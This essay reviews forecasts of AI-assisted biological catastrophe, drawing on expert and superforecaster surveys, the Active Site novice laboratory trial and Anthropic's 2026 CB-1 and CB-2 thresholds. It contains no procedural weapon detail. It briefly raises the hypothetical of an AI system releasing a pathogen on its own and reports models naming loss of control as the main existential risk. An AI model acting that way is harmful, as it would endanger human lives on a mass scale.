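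Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compare weak and powerful attackers more generally. They ask whether, if a biological event occurred, the culprit would more likely be one of the many actors with few resources or one of the few with a lot, such as a government. In their model, an attack consists of several independent steps. The chance of passing each step rises with the attacker's power, slowly at first and then steeply, before leveling off. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

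*Who Should We Fear More* finds that the culprit would probably be powerful, because a small disadvantage at each step becomes a huge one over many steps. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits. In an invented example, a million weak actors each have a 20% chance of passing any step, a hundred powerful ones each have a 90% chance, and all of them try. With eight steps, about 3 weak actors and 43 powerful ones would succeed. With four steps, about 1,600 weak actors and 66 powerful ones would.

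Righetti's figures show the same shift on a smaller scale. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk before AI passes his thresholds and about a fifth afterwards. Sandberg and Nelson may overstate the advantage of powerful actors, though, because they assume that the steps are independent. If a few of the people with little money are unusually good at every step, the group will complete attacks with many steps more often than its average success rate per step suggests.

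The steps may also differ in difficulty, and then the hardest one largely determines who succeeds. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance at each of two steps and a 1% chance at a third. AI that made the two easy steps certain would raise the overall chance of success only from 0.81% to 1%, while AI that raised the chance at the third step to 10% would raise the overall chance to 8.1%. An AI system can therefore do very well on most of the tasks and hardly change the risk if it can't help with the step that stops most people.

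## What experts and superforecasters say when surveyed

Righetti's model depends heavily on one person's judgement. Researchers can reduce that dependence by asking many informed people for the probability of the whole event and combining their answers.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in Oxford in 2008, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie later used. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from an engineered pandemic before 2100 was 2%. Williams's table lists the result as 2.05%, apparently because it adds natural pandemics. The survey was informal, and its respondents had chosen to attend a conference about global disasters, so it is weak evidence of what specialists in general believed.

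A 2005 survey shows why the wording of a question matters. According to Righetti, the experts surveyed estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off several bombs containing chlorine in 2007. If those count, the event happened, but an expert who was thinking of smallpox or a nuclear bomb would say it didn't.

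### How a structured survey works

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a research workshop, defines expert elicitation as the use of formal methods to draw out experts' judgements and combine them into probabilities, with a measure of their uncertainty. One such method is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it to estimate how much language models help attackers.

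The organisers first write a question that specifies the death toll, the period and the kinds of event that count. Each participant studies the evidence and answers alone. The participants then see one another's answers and reasons, discuss them, and revise their answers in private. Finally, the organisers combine the revised answers, usually by taking the median (the middle answer).

Participants first answer alone so that they don't simply adjust someone else's number, as Righetti's reviewers may have done. The discussion that follows spreads facts that only one or two people know, but it also makes the later answers less independent.

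Participants usually give a range as well as a best guess. In the IDEA protocol, the range covers the expert's uncertainty about the right value, not natural variation from year to year. An expert could be sure that the chance of an epidemic is 1% a year without knowing which year one will happen.

People can give very different answers to the same precise question depending on the format they have to use. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points to an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, than when asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among experts, who often have settled views, and among superforecasters,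 who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect one hundredth as large would still be a factor of 10,000, more than the difference between most of the estimates in this field.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their answers. Later stages put experts and superforecasters together. Teams wrote down the best reasons for high and low forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

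The tournament's organizers couldn't reward accurate forecasts about 2100, because nobody will know the answers for decades. They used reciprocal scoring instead for questions about years after 2030, as Hadshar explains in an account of the tournament's AI forecasts. Participants predicted how the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. People who do well at this also tend to forecast accurately over short periods, but nobody knows whether this holds over long ones.

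The high scorers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction than other participants, which might be a reason to trust the low estimates more. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know their colleagues.

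Tournament participants didn't discuss the worst pandemics, because the institute's funders worried that doing so could create information hazards. They forecast the chance of a pathogen killing a tenth of humanity, or causing extinction, only in surveys before and after the tournament, and they gave no reasons. They did discuss biological attacks and pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity. So participants made the extinction forecasts that people often quote without the exchange of arguments that made the tournament unusual.

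The table shows the median forecasts up to 2100, as Williams reports them. The deaths in the first four rows must occur within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
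| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts' median probability that an engineered pathogen will kill at least 1% of humanity is about 2.6 times the superforecasters'. The ratio rises to almost four for 10% of humanity and to 100 for extinction. The two groups therefore disagree much more about whether a terrible pandemic would kill everyone than about whether one will happen. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for 10% implies that an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity would go on to cause extinction about one time in three by the experts' estimates and one time in 80 by the superforecasters'.

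Both groups thought engineered pathogens were the least likely of the tournament's three human-made dangers to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.074%, about seven times their figure for engineered pathogens. Ord, by contrast, considers engineered pandemics more than 30 times as dangerous as nuclear weapons over roughly the same period, though he is counting all existential catastrophes, not only extinction. He and the superforecasters therefore disagree partly about which dangers are worse, and a general tendency to give high or low numbers wouldn't explain that.

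### Forecasts of attacks

In the same tournament, the median superforecaster expected one biological attack by a non-state actor to kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, and the median expert expected two. These forecasts average about 0.04 and 0.07 attacks a year, much higher than the historical rate.

The superforecasters' median probability of an attack by non-state actors that kills more than 100,000 people is 3.8%, or about 0.14% a year over the 28 years. This is close to Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year, but the tournament's death threshold is ten times higher, and its question also covers organised groups.

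The median expert expected no attacks of that size, by states or anyone else. That is hard to reconcile with the 10.25% chance the experts gave that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) by 2100. Some of the difference could come from the second half of the century, and some from accidents. Williams also suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of particular routes, or that they may have been thinking of routes the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

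The forecasters' written arguments show a more basic disagreement about what counts as evidence. Some wanted the historical record to include attempted attacks, or attacks that groups would have made if they had had the weapons. Most counted only attacks that had killed enough people to qualify, so they started from a base rate of zero for most of the questions about attacks. Teams generally expected technology to let more people make dangerous pathogens, but disagreed about how hard it would be to make one that was both deadly and contagious. Many thought biological weapons had little strategic value, because attackers can't aim them precisely and easier weapons are available.

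### Who the experts were

The organisers classed 14 people as "biorisk experts", including eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and a professor, some of whom had more than one role. Six worked on health security, but only one worked in synthetic biology and one in bioengineering. All 14 answered the first survey about catastrophe and extinction, but only seven answered the second, which produced the 1% figure for extinction.

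With seven answers, the median is the fourth highest. Even if the seven specialists had been a random sample of their field, a 95% confidence interval for the field's median would have to run from the lowest answer to the highest. More superforecasters stayed, with 73 of the 89 completing the second survey. Dropouts do not explain the changes between the surveys, since Williams finds the same pattern among the people who answered both.

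The seven were not a random sample either. The institute said it had found some experts through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and through organisations that work on existential risk. It expected its biorisk experts to be more worried than, for example, people attending a conference on global health security. Of all 80 experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, but the share among the 14 biorisk experts could have been different.

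Dropout may have skewed the sample further after recruitment. A commenter on the institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. A simpler explanation for the dropout is that the tournament took a lot of work. One participant, whose teammates were mostly anonymous, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback.

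*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. People who thought AI was very dangerous also tended to give high estimates of the risks from disease and nuclear war. This suggests that a forecast about pathogens partly reflects a person's general view of how fragile civilisation is, which an argument about virology is unlikely to change.

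It is also unclear whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calls the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, while warning that they may be wrong. They may well be the best available, but the experts' extinction forecasts come from just seven people.

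### The July 2025 study

The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study surveyed a larger and more relevant group of experts and asked about the near future. Its 46 experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. Most had a doctorate, and 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The experts answered the survey between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME's article *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict*. Their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%. They then said how each of 13 possible advances in AI would change their estimate, and several of these advances raised the median to around 1.5%. The results for the 22 generalist forecasters were similar.

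This 0.3% doesn't fit well with the tournament's forecast. The experts there gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, or about 0.14% a year. That is almost half of 0.3%, for an event with roughly 800 times as many deaths. If both groups were right and the risk were constant, nearly half of the human-caused epidemics that killed 100,000 people would go on to kill 80 million. The tournament's experts may have expected most of the danger to come later in the century, or they may have been more worried to begin with.

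The study's 0.3% is also weaker support for Righetti's 0.15% than it looks. He is one of the study's thirteen authors, and his model uses forecasts that the institute collected. Because the two estimates draw on some of the same people and data, they would probably be fairly close even if both were wrong.

The 0.3% probably includes accidents, as the later survey by Parry and colleagues does, and accidents could make up a substantial part of it. In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected 0.68 laboratory escapes killing more than 1,000 people by 2050, compared with one terrorist attack of that size. TIME's article is mostly about bioweapons, so readers could think the whole 0.3% comes from attacks.

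### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the 13 advances was for an AI system to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in difficult virology experiments, a skill people usually learn through laboratory practice. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%.

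Most participants expected AI to match the best team only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, when the institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, compared the two. AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, a strong performance on long written questions about biological risk. Some of the advances may already have happened when the participants answered, without their knowing. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that public models had overtaken individual experts many months before the evaluation confirmed it.

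The experts' error about AI progress affects how to read the 0.3%. An overall forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts with and without the advance. If q is the chance that the advance happens in time, and r is the risk if it doesn't, then

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Because r can't be negative, q can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If r is 0.2%, q is about 8%. So anyone who gave both median answers must have thought the advance was unlikely to come in time, as most participants did. After learning that it had happened, they should raise their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, unless they also learned something else relevant.

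TIME draws roughly this conclusion when it says that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. But after seeing their forecast fail, the experts might reasonably decide instead that the test was easier for AI than they had assumed, and that passing it is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do. They may also have been imagining a world in which AI had advanced quickly in many other ways when they gave 1.5%.

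The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen. Parry and colleagues have since asked a very similar question, about human-caused outbreaks in 2028, of a different group made up of 77 forecasters. They ran the survey no earlier than August 2025, at least four months after o3 met the condition. The median estimate was again 0.3%, though under a slightly wider definition that also counts economic damage. It fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results of a laboratory trial with novices.

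If the new group had shared the earlier experts' views and known about o3, its first answer should have been close to 1.5%. The new group may have been more sceptical from the start, or it may have thought that safeguards AI companies had added since then reduced the risk. Either way, the conditional forecast of 1.5% doesn't reliably indicate what forecasters will say once the condition is met.

### Forecasts with safeguards

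In the July 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were also in place. AI companies would have to keep the most advanced models closed and make their restrictions harder to bypass, and companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen both customers and orders.

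The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds to the 0.3% baseline in this scenario (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The estimate applies only if the safeguards are in place, and does not include the chance that governments and companies never adopt them. Someone who thought adoption had a 50% chance would estimate the risk at about 0.8%, halfway between the estimates with safeguards (0.4%) and without them (1.25%). Better measures than the ones the study tested might reduce the remaining 0.4% further.

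In the two main conditional forecasts, the experts' median was 1.25% if an AI system lets half of all non-experts actually make a virus, and 1.5% if one does well on a written test. This order is surprising, because the first system seems much more dangerous. The difference could easily be noise in a sample of 46, but the forecasts suggest that the experts meant something like "several times the present risk" in both cases, and that we can't use their answers to compare one serious advance with another.

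### What a median hides

A median can conceal wide disagreement. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters initially gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. The forecasts in the top quarter were therefore at least 200 times as high as those in the bottom quarter.

The institute's chart of the July 2025 results shows the median for each advance with a 95% confidence interval. The interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the median and is a poor guide to how widely the experts disagreed. If enough people choose round numbers such as 0.1% or 1%, the interval can be narrow even when some answers are thousands of times larger than others.

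A small invented example shows how much the choice between the median and the mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number) can matter:

| Five forecasters' answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.3%, 1%, 10% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, but the highest is 50% | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| The same as the first row, but the middle one is 0.03% | 0.03% | 2.2% |

In the first row, the mean is more than seven times the median, and one person's forecast accounts for almost all of the mean. The median wouldn't change if that person became far more worried, but it would fall tenfold if the middle forecaster became less worried, with little change in the mean.

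Real surveys show the same gap between the mean and the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers whose median estimate of that risk was 5% and whose mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. For the human-caused outbreak in 2028, the mean of the 77 forecasts must have been at least about 0.33%, since a quarter of the answers were 1% or more and another quarter were at least 0.3%. It could have been several times higher if a few people gave answers such as 10%.

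If each forecaster were equally likely to be right, the mean of their answers would be the correct overall probability. But we rarely have reason to trust every answer equally, and one careless answer of 50% would dominate the mean of a small group. The median avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, but that is a drawback when an extreme answer is right. For a decision about a rare disaster, publishing the whole range of answers would be better than publishing only the mean or the median.

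Comparing two medians can be even more misleading, because different people may be in the middle each time. Suppose three forecasters estimate the present risk at 0.01%, 0.3% and 2%. When they consider an advance in AI, the first raises their estimate to 1.5% and the other two don't change theirs. The median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, the same fivefold increase as in the July 2025 study, although two of the three forecasters think the advance makes no difference. The real experts probably didn't answer like this, but one can't rule it out from the two medians alone. To find out how much a typical expert thinks AI matters, one has to calculate each person's increase and then take the median of those increases.

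### Surveys of AI systems

Some researchers now use AI systems to simulate expert panels, which is cheap and avoids the problem of participants dropping out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that workshop participants saw this as a possible supplement to human panels, or even a replacement, though some were concerned that nobody had yet validated it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a simulated panel of language models alongside its human one.

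Language models' estimates also vary much less than people's, which could easily be mistaken for accuracy. When researchers asked them the question that the 1,321 AI researchers had answered, the models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human answers varied five times as much. The models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is probably closer to one estimate repeated many times than to many independent estimates. Ten per cent is also Ord's published estimate for AI, which was presumably in most of the models' training data.

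Loss of control over AI was the main cause of an existential catastrophe in 88% of the models' answers. Malicious use, the category that would include bioterrorism, was almost never the answer. Each answer gave only one main cause, so an answer of loss of control doesn't rule out an AI-assisted biological attack, and the survey had no question about the probability of one.

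## How tests of AI systems change the estimates

In the July 2025 study, the fivefold increase in the experts' risk estimate depended on an AI system's score on a written test. AI companies also use tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. But a test measures what a model, or a person using it, can do in an artificial setting. Using the result to estimate the probability that somebody causes an epidemic takes several steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each step.

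### From written answers to attacks

A model's own test score can greatly overstate what its users can do. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Some of those models may be newer than the ones the novices used, but the novices would probably still have done better by copying the AI's answers. They may have asked poor questions or failed to recognise good answers.

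*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on a wider set of biology tasks done on a computer. This result doesn't justify multiplying a risk estimate by four, because accuracy on test questions isn't one of the probabilities in a risk chain. The chance of solving all the problems in a laboratory project depends on how many there are, whether mistakes are visible, and how often one can try again.

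The same test score is compatible with very different chances of success, depending on whether the user can notice the AI system's mistakes and try again. Suppose a project involves ten separate problems and the system answers each correctly 60% of the time. If a single wrong answer ruins the project, the chance of success is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. If the user notices every mistake and gets three independent tries at each problem, the chance is about 52%.

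An attack requires much more than success in the laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* noted in 2024 that no empirical study had connected better access to information with the later stages of an attack, and recommended studying every stage. The experiments it reviewed had only tested planning. One of them, with three small groups of students, did not compare AI with the internet. Two larger ones did, with 45 participants at the research organisation RAND and 100 at OpenAI, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because much stronger models have replaced the ones the participants used.

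### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory comes from Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had hardly any laboratory experience. One group could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous biology turned off.

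Both groups worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completing three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on most other measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and AI users succeeded about six days sooner.

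Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome. Several versions of the model gave similar overall results, however. The table shows success with AI divided by success without it, so 1 means no effect.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
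|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Three core tasks, from the model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, from the model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The figure of about 1.4 that people quote from this trial is in the last row and describes a single hypothetical task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would be 2.9 times as high. The model's estimate for the actual core tasks is much lower, presumably because AI users did slightly worse than the others at one of them.

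### What the trial can exclude

A fivefold benefit from mid-2025 models is very unlikely, at least for novices like these. It would have meant about 25 successes in the AI group instead of four. A doubling is much harder to exclude. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder than expected.

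Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. By a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold improvement on a success rate of 6.6%, a study would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, more than twenty times as many as this one had.

The trial also tests one of the two conditions in Righetti's scenario where AI raises the annual risk from 0.15% to about 1%. The condition is that AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points. In the trial, the share who completed the core tasks was 1.4 points lower with AI, with a standard 95% interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not meet the condition, though Righetti allows three months instead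 of the trial's eight weeks and the tasks are not identical. Righetti is one of the trial's two senior authors.

The trial's result can also be used as an input to his chain. If AI multiplies the ability of STEM graduates and of people without STEM degrees by 1.32, and nothing else changes, the annual risk I calculated by hand from his inputs rises from 0.16% to about 0.18%.

The two ends of the interval give 0.15% and 0.22%. The effect is small mainly because about three-quarters of the baseline risk comes from people with biology PhDs, and the trial included none of them.

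In the control group, which worked without AI, 6.6% of participants completed the core tasks. That gives later trials a baseline, which experts had disagreed about for years. Righetti assumed that about 1% of STEM graduates could make a known virus without AI. The trial doesn't show that his figure is too low, because it supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people attempt the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

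Other features of the trial could make AI look less useful than it is. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. In a personal post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors warns that real users might learn to use the same models more effectively over time, and that other people might build tools that make those models more helpful. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, so more practice might not have helped much.

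The trial's biggest limitation is its timing. The strongest models became available only partway through, and by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, AI companies had released newer models. METR's post proposes running such trials about twice a year. The first one cost $1.9 million, but according to the post, a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

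### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known to them, 77 forecasters predicted how many participants would complete the core tasks. Parry and colleagues report these median forecasts:

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

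The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to start. But they expected AI to increase success by a third, almost exactly the 1.32-fold increase from the later statistical model, while the superforecasters expected it to double. With only 17 virologists this may be luck, but which group was most accurate depends on whether one wants to predict the success rate or the effect of AI.

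Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change given that the forecasters had expected AI to more than double novices' success and then learned that it had no detectable effect.

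One reason could be that they never thought novices posed most of the risk. They expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Most of their remaining 0.2% must then come from other sources, such as laboratory accidents, governments, or people who already have the skills.

Their answers about hypothetical results fit this reading. If a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without, the median forecast would be 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if AI users' success stayed at 5%. So a fivefold increase in novices' ability would roughly double the risk. In Righetti's chain, multiplying the ability of his two less qualified groups by five also roughly doubles the annual risk, from 0.16% to 0.33%. Both results imply that much of the risk doesn't depend on novices, though their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because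 his model and these forecasts come from overlapping groups of people.

### Why the forecast stayed at 0.3%

The July 2025 experts estimated 1.5% if AI met a certain condition. AI had already met that condition when the 77 forecasters gave their first answer of 0.3%, so they can't all have accepted the earlier experts' reasoning.

The new forecasters were different people from the earlier group, and 30 of the 77 were superforecasters, who tend to give lower numbers. But the superforecasters alone can't explain the gap. A quarter of the 77 gave 1% or more, so at most 19 gave more than 1%. Even if all 19 were experts, at least 28 of the 47 experts gave 1% or less. The new experts were therefore less worried than the earlier group had expected to be, perhaps because they were more sceptical to begin with.

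The wording of the question explains little of the difference between the two surveys' estimates, because they asked about very similar events. New safeguards could have lowered the estimate. The package of safeguards in the July 2025 study cut the risk in a similar scenario to 0.4%, which is close to the new panel's estimate, and Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025. But the package also required companies to keep the most advanced models closed and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A forecaster who attributed the whole difference to new safeguards would have to think that part of the package works about as well as all of it.

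People may also exaggerate when they answer conditional questions. Asking about a single development can make it seem important. When the development happens, it is one news item among many, so they may react to it less.

The later survey contains some evidence for this. Before learning the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When Parry and colleagues asked the panel to suppose that 25% would succeed, the median risk estimate was 0.7%, more than twice as high, even though the supposed result was close to what the forecasters already expected. The comparison is imperfect because the hypothetical trial would take place a year later and assumed a lower success rate without AI, and because the two medians may come from different people. It is still the most direct evidence available on any of the three explanations.

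If conditional forecasts do exaggerate, the 1.5% is stronger evidence that experts think such an advance would raise the risk than it is of the size of the increase. The 0.3% or 0.2% could still be too low, because forecasters can also underreact to a real change, particularly one they learn about from a test score.

### How much protection hands-on skill provides

Sceptics have long argued that AI can supply information but not the practical skill that laboratory work requires. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes specialist training and access to a good laboratory as formidable barriers for malicious actors. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells.

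The trial gives this view some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they learned more from watching someone do the work than from reading about it. Over time, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, replied to the sceptics in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They distinguish basic techniques, which people can learn in weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but think the simplest kinds of misuse wouldn't need it. As evidence that basic skills are common, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022.

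Most of those graduates learned from teachers, with classmates around them and no need for secrecy, so they don't show what an isolated beginner could do. The trial is a better test. More than half of the people without AI or a teacher learned to grow cells, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected, so basic skill was easier to acquire than the sceptics thought. But only about one in seventeen people completed all three core tasks, which suggests that putting several skills together was harder than most forecasters thought.

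A second reply concerns why the AI users failed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one of the core tasks, which begins with some decisions on a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had made the right decisions and then mostly failed in the hands-on work. They found from the notebooks that only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on work was 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original analysis.

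Many participants had therefore failed because of bad advice rather than poor lab technique. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers. This matters for forecasting because better models can give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

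Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for that task. If all of them had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed it, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly were likely to be more careful in the laboratory. The reanalysis also covers only the AI group, so it can't show how much better a newer model would be than the internet. And it compares the models' advice, so it again doesn't test whether good advice leads to success in the laboratory.

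It is reasonable to expect 2026 models to have a larger effect than the trial found, but there is not yet a good basis for estimating how much larger. The forecasters who predicted 7% for a repeat in 2026 made their predictions before this reanalysis appeared. If Active Site repeats the trial and finds 15% or 20%, that would support the view that bad advice was the main obstacle. Another result near 6% would support the sceptics, and would be much more reassuring than the first because the models are better.

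### What AI developers concluded in 2026

Developers have to decide how to release a model long before anyone could finish a trial like Active Site's, so they rely mostly on written tests, planning exercises and the opinions of experts who try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, is one of the more detailed reports of such evidence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners.

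Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to produce and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of that kind. CB-1 corresponds roughly to the wider access described earlier, and CB-2 to the higher ceiling.

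The company treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it says it is hard to be fully confident either way. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The model's main weaknesses were in coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious errors.

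In its July report on a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again placed the model above the threshold for known weapons and below the one for new weapons. The company also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, according to its *Transparency Hub*. As recently as June, it had said that the previous version, Sonnet 5, gave limited help to people without the necessary ability.

None of these documents gives a probability of an attack. Anthropic calls the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible", and the risk from new ones low but higher than for any previous model. One reader could take "low" to mean 1% and another 0.01%. Both descriptions assume that the safeguards are in place, so readers can infer little from them about the risk from the same model without safeguards.

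A company's decision to treat a model as dangerous also doesn't show that it is. A cautious company should apply strong safeguards even if it thinks there is only a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, but anyone estimating the risk has to include that chance in the calculation. If somebody gave Mythos 5 a 20% chance of meeting Righetti's conditions, the annual risk would be 0.2 × 1.05% + 0.8 × 0.15%, or 0.33%, before any reduction for safeguards. Using 1.05% would assume that the model certainly meets the conditions.

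Results also depend on how the company defines its threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, records that Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2. The threshold used to concern helping moderately resourced teams that have expert support, but now requires a model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it also believes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances, which sounds closer to the old wording. A rating below CB-2 therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who is mainly worried about teams that already have experts.

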